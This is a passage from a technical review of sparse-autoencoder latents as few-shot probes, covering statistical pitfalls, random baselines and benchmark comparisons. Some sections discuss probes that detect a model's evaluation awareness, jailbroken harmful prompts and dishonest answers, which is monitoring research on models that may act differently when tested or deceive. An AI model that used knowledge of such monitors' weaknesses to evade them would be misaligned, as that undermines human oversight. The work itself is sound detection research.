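Suppose that an SAE for the chatbot has 73,728 latents. The researcher takes ten labelled prompts, five harmful and five harmless, and looks for a latent that fires on exactly the harmful ones. Suppose also that the latents are pure noise, and that each fires on a random half of all inputs. A latent then agrees with all $n$ labels with probability $1/2^n$, so the expected number of perfect matches is

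$$\frac{73{,}728}{2^{10}} = 72 \ \text{ for 10 labels}, \qquad \frac{73{,}728}{2^{20}} \approx 0.07 \ \text{ for 20 labels}.$$

With ten labels, the researcher would find about 72 seemingly perfect detectors of harmful requests. With 20, there would usually be none.

New examples expose these matches because nothing connects them to the label. Each has a 50% chance of being right about the next prompt, so about 36 of the 72 would still fit the labels after one new prompt, and about 18 after two. Their accuracy on a large test set would be about 50%.

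Real latents differ from this picture in ways that can lower or raise the expected number of chance matches. Most fire rarely. A latent that fires on a share $p$ of inputs will fire on all five harmful prompts and none of the five harmless ones with probability $p^5(1-p)^5$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. If every latent fired on 1% of inputs, a chance match anywhere in the dictionary would be extremely unlikely. But a latent has many chances to fire in a long prompt. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs of this size in which about 160 latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary, fire per token. At that rate, if tokens were independent, a typical latent would fire somewhere in about 20% of 100-token prompts, and the expected number of matches would rise back to seven or eight.

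The researcher may also use a latent's strength and choose the cut-off after seeing the labels. If the strengths were random and never equal, all five harmful prompts would outscore all five harmless ones in one latent out of 252, which gives about 290 matches. Many real latents respond to similar things, so chance matches tend to come in groups.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called *knockoffs* to deal with this problem. The study used the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. Without using the labels, Enkhbayar built an artificial copy of each latent that was meant to have the same correlations with the other latents. Enkhbayar then fitted a logistic regression on the latents and copies together, which gave each latent a weight $\beta_j$ and its copy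 a weight $\tilde\beta_j$, and computed $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.

A latent unrelated to the label is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least $t$ is therefore an estimate of how many of those that win by at least $t$ did so by luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method uses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1 .$$

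This method selected 129 latents. It limits false discoveries, not missed ones, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. A good latent could be missed simply because a similar one received the weight instead. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how the latents vary, and Enkhbayar used a bell curve, which fits poorly when a latent is often exactly zero. The method is little help in a few-shot test. Because of the 1 in the numerator, it can't select fewer than ten latents at this setting, and ten labels are far too few to estimate the weights well.

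### Choosing the layer and reporting the winner

Searching more layers offsets the benefit of more labels. Gemma 2 2B, the model on which Korznikov and colleagues trained most of their SAEs, has 26 layers. Searching a random dictionary at every layer would yield about 1,870 perfect matches with ten labels, and nearly two even with 20.

Researchers usually choose the layer and other settings on *validation* examples, kept separate from the ones used to train the probe. The separation helps only if they don't also report the validation score as the result. Suppose the probes on all 26 layers are equally good, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, the best of the 26 would more likely than not get at least 18 of 20 validation examples (90%) right, but it would still be right only 70% of the time on new examples. In practice, the inflation is smaller because neighbouring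 layers tend to make the same mistakes. Enkhbayar's study has a version of this problem. Its classifier was right 77.4% of the time, but on the same sentences used to select the latents and set the weights.

Choosing settings on validation labels is legitimate if the final test uses other examples, but it changes what "few-shot" means. If a researcher trains a probe on ten labeled prompts after using 500 others to pick the layer, the result depends on 510 labels. Marked object locations in images also count as labels if they are used to tune a threshold, as a later section discusses.

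### Give-aways in the examples

Fresh examples do not help if they contain the same misleading cue as the old ones. The probes for evaluation awareness in the previous section are vulnerable to this, because test questions usually have a recognizable format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's purpose from its format. Such probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Devbunova trained one this way on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, matching the lengths of the two kinds of prompt so that the probe could not use length to tell them apart. A language model then rewrote the ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The table shows how often the probe classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

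| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was almost perfect on the contrast it was trained on, but almost always wrong when a request's format and purpose conflicted. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had practically no effect. So the probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark question.

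Devbunova takes the second row as a sign that a probe can learn the real distinction when format no longer predicts the label. This is less certain, because a probe trained on all four kinds could have learned to recognise where each came from, and it would then do just as well on new examples from the same sources. The conversational test items were all first turns of dialogues from one dataset, so they may contain little that indicates a test, and one language model wrote all the reformatted requests.

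Removing one clue can also reveal another. In an early version of the reformatted requests, the rewriting model sometimes filled in an answer, and the usual probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94–95%.

Wording can matter as much as format. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that directions for evaluation awareness built from different phrasings of the same contrast agreed much less than directions built from one phrasing on separate halves of the examples. The ranking of models also changed with the phrasing. Collecting more examples with the same phrasing can't fix this, but averaging over several phrasings can.

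### The noise in a small test

Even without any leakage, a score on a small test set is a rough estimate. If a probe's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent examples, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

An accuracy of 80% on 20 examples has a standard error of about 9 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 examples. The error is larger when comparing methods, so if one scores 80% and another 70%, each on its own 20 examples, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points.

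How well a probe performs depends partly on which examples happened to train it, and a larger test set can't remove that luck. Ten harmful prompts about poison will give a different probe from ten about fraud, and testing either probe on a thousand prompts will only measure more precisely how good it is.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured some of this noise in SAEBench by running its tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. When the probe could use only one latent, its average accuracy over five datasets was 72.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Two single runs would have to differ by about 3.5 points before we could be reasonably confident that the difference was real. In a version of the test with 113 datasets, a difference of 0.4 points was enough.

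Chanin also trained four slight variants of one SAE design three times each. On nine of the scores, including single-latent probing, a different variant won in each of the three runs. Someone who trained each variant only once would therefore have picked the winner on those scores mostly by luck.

Chanin also looked at SAEBench's two tests that switch latents off, and found a problem other than noise. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training makes an SAE worse. This is good evidence against those tests at that setting, even though repeated runs might give consistent results.

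### When random directions really do track a concept

Chance matches disappear on fresh examples. But in a large dictionary with tens of thousands of random directions, one may lie close enough to a concept's direction to predict the label fairly well on any number of new inputs, even though the SAE hasn't learned anything.

How close the best direction comes depends on how many dimensions matter. We can measure closeness by the cosine $\rho$ of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. If activations vary equally in all directions, following a bell curve, and the label says which side of the average an input falls on along the concept's direction, then a readout along the other direction is right with probability

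$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi} .$$

Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. If they varied equally in all of them, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09, and its readout would be right 53% of the time. But real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If they effectively varied in only 50 dimensions, the best cosine would be about 0.55 and the accuracy about 69%.

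Ten labels would not be enough to find this direction, because the lucky matches would vastly outnumber it. Collecting more labels rules out the lucky matches and makes the direction easier to find, which removes the first problem and can make the second more visible.

### Korznikov and colleagues' random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of an SAE's apparent success could come from random parts. They began with the artificial activations described in the first section. Three of four SAE designs missed more than 90% of the planted directions when some directions were much more common than others. When all directions were equally common, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance, and one of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. They suggest that TopK's strict limit on how many latents may fire on each input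 left less room for alternative solutions.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives another reason to distrust explained variance. In some models, a few huge activations put nearly all the variance along a single direction. The paper's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

The artificial test is harder than the real problem in at least one respect, because about 20 directions were active at once in 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B used about 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions. But the easier version was solvable, since TopK's result on it was near-perfect. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their planted directions were active independently, unlike features in real networks. They also ran the four designs on another artificial benchmark with more realistic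 correlations, and TopK again recovered the directions best.

For real language models, they used baselines instead. They trained SAEs on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared each with three versions that were partly random:

- In the **frozen decoder**, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, but the encoder, which decides when each latent fires, can still learn.
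- In the **frozen encoder**, the encoder's weights stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the dictionary directions can learn.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, the encoder learns freely, and the dictionary directions can also move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

In the main comparison, the baselines score 0.87 for interpretability, while ordinary SAEs score 0.90. The corresponding scores are 0.69 and 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing. The interpretability score comes from the same kind of automated procedure that Heap and colleagues used, and the editing test is the one where the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan. The next table gives more detailed results for one design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

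| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the ordinary SAE on everything. The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the random directions and used the better one for each baseline. Across all models, layers and designs in their main comparison, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines and the ordinary SAE perform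 equally well. The 3-point gap in single-latent probing is also smaller than the 3.5 points that Chanin found necessary for comparing single runs of a similar test.

The baselines also differ in how random they are. A probe uses the strengths of the latents, which the encoder computes, so a baseline with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder still gives the probe trained features. The frozen encoder is the better control for probing. Guessing scores 0.5, and the frozen-encoder baseline achieved about 62% of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing with one latent (0.138 of 0.221) and about 66% with five. That is a lot for an encoder with random weights, but a sizeable part of the advantage still seems to come from training.

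Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen decoder's directions have practically no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, far closer than a random direction would get. When the team raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, so this freedom to move explains only part of the result.

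The editing scores need a different reference point, because making no edit scores about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the ordinary SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These similar scores are weak evidence about the baselines, because the ordinary SAE's edits had almost no effect at that layer.

The interpretability results are harder to dismiss. Many latents in the partly random SAEs matched abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and other positive traits. Even with the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues ran this test only once per SAE, but a convincing description is weak evidence that training discovered a feature.

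They present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs. They did not test related methods such as transcoders, which approximate what a part of the network computes. They hypothesize that the baselines succeed because the encoder learns to pick a useful combination from a large set of nearly random directions.

All these dictionaries read activations from a trained network, so if a partly random one contains a latent that detects harmful requests, I think the network must have made the distinction fairly easy to read. Success on a few-shot test may therefore be evidence about the network, provided that the same procedure does worse on an untrained network or the raw text. It is not evidence that the SAE found the network's own unit for the concept, since other directions do almost as well. Comparison with a random dictionary tests whether the success is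 due to the SAE, while comparison with a random network, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment, tests whether it is due to the network's training.

### Concept scores that contain more than the concept

Concept bottleneck models, such as the one that competed with SHIFT, are meant to make predictions explainable by basing them on named concepts. One part of the model predicts concepts, such as "has black wings", from the input, and another predicts the final label, such as the species of bird, from those concepts alone. But most of these models pass on a graded score for each concept instead of a yes or no, and the score can contain much more information than the concept. A good final prediction therefore doesn't necessarily show that the concepts are informative.

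Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. They removed every four and five from both the training and the test images, so neither concept applied to any image, and a model that used only the concepts would be right 50% of the time. They trained one network to predict the concepts, without using the odd or even labels, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the first network's scores. The second network was right 69% of the time.

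The scores varied with the general appearance of the digit. They can't have measured resemblance to a four, because the first network had never been given one. The score for "is a four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Meaningless concepts can predict a label well if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of images with a random plane and called one side the concept. On the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, a classifier given graded scores for one such concept told odd from even with 59% accuracy. With scores for 100 such concepts, accuracy rose to 92%. Rounding each score to yes or no reduced the leakage of label information, but 100 concepts still gave 78%. A large random dictionary has a similar effect, since its many arbitrary measurements together preserve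 most of what was in the input.

In other cases, rounding removes the entire effect. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports an artificial task on which graded concepts gave 99.5% accuracy and rounded concepts gave 48.6%.

Training both parts of the model together can make the leakage worse, because the task labels then shape the concept scores directly. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had only two of them. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The bottleneck model, which had to predict them, reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

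Leakage is hard to notice because it usually improves the model's accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted concepts. If the second classifier does better, the predicted concepts must contain extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the concept labels between images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the task, so any remaining success on the task must come from something else. The paper's own design passed its leakage tests, but an earlier design that gets its concepts without human labels leaked strongly through its graded scores.

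Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to them will often be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage *benign* if the extra information fills this gap and stays separate from the part of the representation that encodes the concept. A person can then still correct a concept and get a sensible change in the prediction. In a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled units was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model with very little leakage. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, and their final classifiers relied on mostly the same concepts.

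This is a good argument for building such models, but it also shows why task accuracy is poor evidence about concepts, since nearly 26 points of the better model's accuracy came from outside the 22 named concepts. A probe on SAE latents has the same weakness if it uses their exact activation strengths. A latent named "violent words" might help detect harmful requests because its strength also varies with the length or tone of the text. A simple check is to record only whether each latent fires, as *Qwen-Scope* did, and see how much of the accuracy remains.

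### Precautions

The most important precaution is to find a feature with one set of labels and test it with another. A researcher with enough labels can use one set to select latents and fit the probe, a second to choose the layer and settings, and a third, only once, to measure the result. All the labels in the first two sets count toward the number of shots. Choosing between whole methods requires the same separation, which is the idea behind the "quiver of arrows" comparison in the next section.

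Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, separate selecting latents from testing them, even though they have no human labels for many of their concepts. They look for latents in face-recognition networks that match descriptions such as "wearing a baseball hat", and they get their labels from a model that scores how well an image fits a text. They use one set of phrasings to select the latents and a different set to measure whether strengthening a latent has the intended effect on a reconstructed face. This keeps them from rewarding a latent for matching a quirk of one phrasing. But the same scoring model provides both sets of labels, so a mistake it makes under every phrasing would go undetected.

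When there are too few labels to divide, the researcher can at least shuffle them and repeat the entire search, including the choice of latents and layer, to see how well it does by chance. In the example with 72 chance matches, the search would find a perfect latent for the shuffled labels too, so the original match would no longer look impressive. Shuffling only after choosing the latents would miss this, because most of the luck comes from that choice.

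Repeating the experiment with new random choices shows how much the result depends on chance. A researcher can draw many sets of ten training examples and report the spread of scores as well as the average. Some repeats should also change the wording of the prompts, since phrasing affects the result. The result can also depend on the random start used to train the SAE. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much switching each one off harmed the language model. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no close counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE largely fixed this in the affected models, and 73–99.5% of the top 50 then recurred.

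Finally, the researcher can run the same search with the same labels on a partly random dictionary. It has to be the same size as the real one, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of a good match. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines on the same data as the SAE, repeating the runs where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a single verdict. The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for a few-shot probe.

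## Do extracted features help when labels are scarce?

If an SAE's latents are the concepts a network works with, a readout that uses only a few of them should need fewer labels than one that uses the raw activations, and it should make fewer mistakes when the inputs change.

The argument for using extracted features is that they give a probe fewer ways to overfit. A linear probe on raw activations can fit almost any labelling of 20 prompts, so it can exploit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless ones. A probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights, and if those latents represent concepts like violence and fraud, it can't use most of those accidental differences.

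An SAE's encoder is nearly linear, so a linear probe on the raw activations can imitate much of what a probe on the SAE's latents does, and it can also use information the SAE failed to capture. With plenty of good labels and familiar inputs, we should expect the probe on raw activations to perform better. The informative tests are those with few labels, wrong labels or unfamiliar inputs.

The labels also have to be enough to identify the right latents. Picking 16 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 takes about 180 bits, and 20 yes-or-no labels supply at most 20. So the prediction is most plausible for tasks for which one or two latents are almost enough.

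### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the prediction on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, which ranged from easy (whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room") to hard (whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page). They used the activation of each prompt's last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They chose that layer because the baselines did best there, which may have favoured them slightly. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

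Five baselines used the raw activations:

- logistic regression with a penalty on large weights;
- logistic regression on only the main directions in which the activations vary;
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

The SAE probes were the logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents described in the first section.

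With this many methods, the best test score is partly luck, just as it is when a researcher tries every layer. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a protocol they call the *quiver of arrows*. Let $B$ be the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes. From any set $A$, the researcher picks the method with the best validation score,

$$m^*(A) = \underset{m \in A}{\arg\max}\ \text{AUC}_{\text{val}}(m),$$

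and only then looks at the test data. The value of the SAE probes is the improvement from having them available:

$$\text{gain} = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B \cup S)\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B)\big).$$

If all the methods are equally good, the expected gain is zero, because a lucky validation score doesn't carry over to the test data.

The protocol needs validation data that resemble the test data. This requirement wasn't met when some labels were wrong or the test inputs had changed, so in those cases Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

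| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of labels | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | Slightly worse with SAE probes |
| Few labels | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | Share of positives, from 5% to 95% | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any share |
| Wrong labels | Share of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | One against one | SAE probe no better |
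| Changed inputs | 8 datasets, each with 300 altered test examples | One against one | SAE probe often worse |

The protocol selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets when labels were plentiful and for up to 40 in the harder conditions, so the lack of a gain was not because SAE probes were never selected.

The quiver is a demanding test when labels are very scarce, because the same few examples have to train the probes and choose between them. An SAE probe that was better on a third of the datasets would help little if researchers couldn't use validation scores to identify which third. The result is therefore stronger evidence that SAE probes don't help researchers in practice than that they never learn faster than other probes.

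Latents can fail when the inputs are altered. One latent detected "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 after translation into French because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on altered inputs by 0.02 and 0.05 on two datasets, a small gain compared with the original drop. So even latents with suitable descriptions often stopped working when the inputs changed, and irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

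One result on wrong labels looks more favourable. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent agreed with the majority more often than logistic regression did, although both had been trained on the original labels. This could be a real advantage, because a single latent has too little freedom to learn the labelling errors. But the majority's answer on these sentences is by definition the opposite of the original label, so a coin toss would agree with it half the time, and a probe that reproduced the original labels perfectly would never agree with it. Over all the sentences, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate.

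### The advantage that went away

Kantamneni and colleagues initially reported the opposite. In an earlier experiment on about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They concluded that SAEs were useful when there were fewer than about 100 training examples.

These win rates are compatible with the later result. With few examples, the SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses, so a researcher would have to know in advance which datasets suited the probes to benefit from them. The earlier experiment also used test scores to choose the dictionary and the best baseline, which nobody can do in practice.

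A second advantage disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had found that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes on one dataset when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the SAE probe won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when it used only the last token. The baselines in both comparisons used only the last token.

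Part of that improvement could come simply from reading more of the text. The obvious control, taking the highest value of each entry of the raw activations, is a poor one, because a single entry rarely means anything. They instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to read:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \frac{e^{\,q^\top x_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q^\top x_s}}\; v^\top x_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation of token $t$, the vector $q$ determines each token's weight, and $v$ determines how that token affects the answer. When both methods could use either the last token or all tokens, the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%.

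There was little sign that better SAEs would change this result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and the newer ones did only slightly better, by a margin smaller than the noise.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more detailed test of the second half of the prediction, that a few latents should generalise better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

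The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included one of four *jailbreaks*, pieces of text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. The team also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. For the final test they used other datasets, two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and new innocent instructions, such as a request to put the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar test examples.

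The linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did worse on both, though it came close in some cases. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but they lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones than the linear probe did, the reverse of what the team had expected.

Several checks suggest that the failure did not depend on the particular SAE or the method of choosing latents. The public SAEs for this model had never seen its chat replies, so the team trained them further on such replies. That clearly improved the single-latent probes but did not eliminate the gap. Choosing latents by their class averages or by a penalised regression made little difference. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation did only slightly worse than one on the activation itself, so most of the relevant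 information survived the SAE but was apparently hard to extract with a few latents.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the SAE, because the linear probe benefited from data that the SAE had helped to clean. By looking at the latents that best separated the two classes, the team noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other give-aways before comparing the probes. The SAE may have been the quickest way to find the flaw, but it was probably not the only one. In a dataset of human-written and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They found the same cue by running their logistic regression probe over ordinary text.

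This experiment used over 4,000 labelled examples, so it tests whether a few latents are enough, not a few labels. The negative result is harder to explain away because finding five good latents is much easier with 4,000 examples than with 20. Marks disputes the prediction itself, arguing that sparse probes might not generalise much better even with a perfect SAE. The team also came to doubt that a perfect SAE would necessarily perform better.

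### What a few latents leave out

More recently, Delisle and Tan measured how much accuracy probes lose when they use few latents. They trained probes on four tasks: film review sentiment, product review sentiment, news topics, and emotions. Each probe used either latents or raw activations, averaged over up to 64 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy for four of their eight models. Random guessing would score about 35%.

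| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 59.7% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

In all eight models, the raw activations beat 20 selected latents by 5 to 7 points and 100 by 1 to 4 points. The selected latents were still quite useful, since 20 chosen at random scored only 46–48%. But some of the information that helps predict the label was spread over more than 100 latents.

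Removing the activations' dominant direction before training made the SAEs' most important latents more reproducible, but it changed the average accuracy of the 20-latent probes by less than one point in every model. So the instability of those latents does not explain the gap. The size of the SAEs might explain some of it, since they had only 3,072 to 16,384 latents, compared with up to a million in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. They were also trained on only five million tokens. These experiments used up to 2,000 training examples per class, so they provide little evidence about scarce labels.

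The gap also appears outside language models. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a network that analyses data from particle detectors. A linear probe on its 256-dimensional activations predicted errors in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's validation criteria for that task.

### Classifiers for unsafe text

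Some studies report that SAEs outperform baselines, and these results deserve the same scrutiny. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used public SAEs for Gemma 2 to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages in several languages. They summed each latent's activation over all tokens, recorded only whether the sum exceeded 1, and trained a logistic regression on these binary values for every latent in the dictionary. On toxic messages, this classifier reached F1 scores of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for a probe on raw activations.

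That baseline used only the last token. The other baseline, a weighted word count, used the whole text but not the language model. Neither shows how well a probe on raw activations would perform if it used every token.

Delisle and Tan's results suggest that how activations are read from the tokens matters a lot. With the same SAEs and 20 latents each time, averaging over tokens gave accuracies 8 to 18 points higher than using the last token alone. Such a difference could easily explain Gallifant and colleagues' advantage of about five points. Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, because a better way of reading all the tokens removed more than half of the SAE's wins.

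The study does not support the prediction about few latents either. When Gallifant and colleagues kept only the 10 to 50 latents with the largest gaps between classes, the F1 score fell to 0.75–0.80, below the score for raw activations. These small sets did better than the full dictionary when averaged over all combinations of languages and layers, so they may be the steadier choice. The smallest training sets were a tenth the size of the full ones, but the reported ranges combine all training sizes, so they don't show whether the SAE's advantage grew as labels became scarcer.

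### Proteins from 24 sequences

The most promising result with scarce labels comes from biology, where each label can require a laboratory measurement. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, predicted how well mutated proteins work, for example how brightly they glow. They used ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences. For each of six sets of measurements, they fine-tuned ESM2 on related natural proteins and trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on its activations. They then fitted a linear regression to 8, 24, 96 or 384 labelled sequences.

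The baselines were the same regression fitted to ESM2's activations and to its output scores. Performance was the rank correlation between predicted and measured function, where 1 means the predicted order is perfect and 0 means there is no correlation. The table shows results averaged over the six sets of measurements, with randomly sampled test sequences.

| Labelled sequences | SAE latents | ESM2 activations | ESM2 output scores | Sets on which the SAE was strictly best |
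|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 3 of 6 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 3 of 6 |
| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 5 of 6 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 2 of 6 |

The results partly match the prediction. The latents have a small advantage up to 96 sequences, which almost vanishes at 384. Tsui and colleagues report that the SAE won 67% of these comparisons, though this seems to count three ties (to two decimal places) as wins. The figure fell to 58% when they added four harder tests, such as predicting the effect of mutations at positions absent from the training data.

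The SAE's advantage over the activations is small compared with the noise. With 24 sequences, the SAE's correlation on a single set of measurements typically varied by 0.05 to 0.14 between runs. Two-thirds of its average lead at that size came from one protein, green fluorescent protein, for which ESM2's output scores did even better than the SAE.

It is also doubtful that only a few latents were responsible. The regression used all 4,096 latents, more than the number of entries in the activations. Tsui and colleagues argue that the useful signal was still concentrated, because the largest 5% of the weights accounted for 38% of the variation in weights, compared with 28% for the activations. But the other 95% still accounted for most of the variation.

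The baselines were weaker than the five that Kantamneni and colleagues used. It would be useful to know how the SAE compares with a regression on the activations' main directions of variation, or with a random dictionary like those of Korznikov and colleagues. The method of combining positions may also matter. Averaging the latents over a protein preserves some information about how often each one fires, which averaging the raw activations can lose. If that explains the gain, an SAE would be a convenient way to get it, but other methods might work too.

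### Two newer trials with very few labels

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAEs that capture the subject of a passage and not just its words. Their Cross-Chunk design encodes a passage's average activation and learns to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage. They trained probes to sort scientific papers into eight fields, using 1 to 256 labelled examples per field. Cross-Chunk did better than the other SAEs on average over these training sizes. It also did better on papers from later years, classifying 82.9% of them correctly.

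This is good evidence that the training objective affects how quickly a probe learns from an SAE's latents. But the comparison was only between SAE designs, so it doesn't show that probes need fewer labels with latents than with raw activations. The task also suits Cross-Chunk particularly well, because neighbouring passages in a paper share its field.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a different kind of scarcity. They had only 1 to 10 examples of spam or of dishonest answers, but hundreds or thousands of normal ones, as a company might when looking for rare misbehaviour in its models. They tested several kinds of probe on raw activations, as well as probes on the 1,024 SAE latents with the largest gaps between the two classes. They kept only spam emails that the model could recognise as spam and dishonest answers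 to questions it knew the answer to, so a probe's failure would be hard to blame on the model's ignorance.

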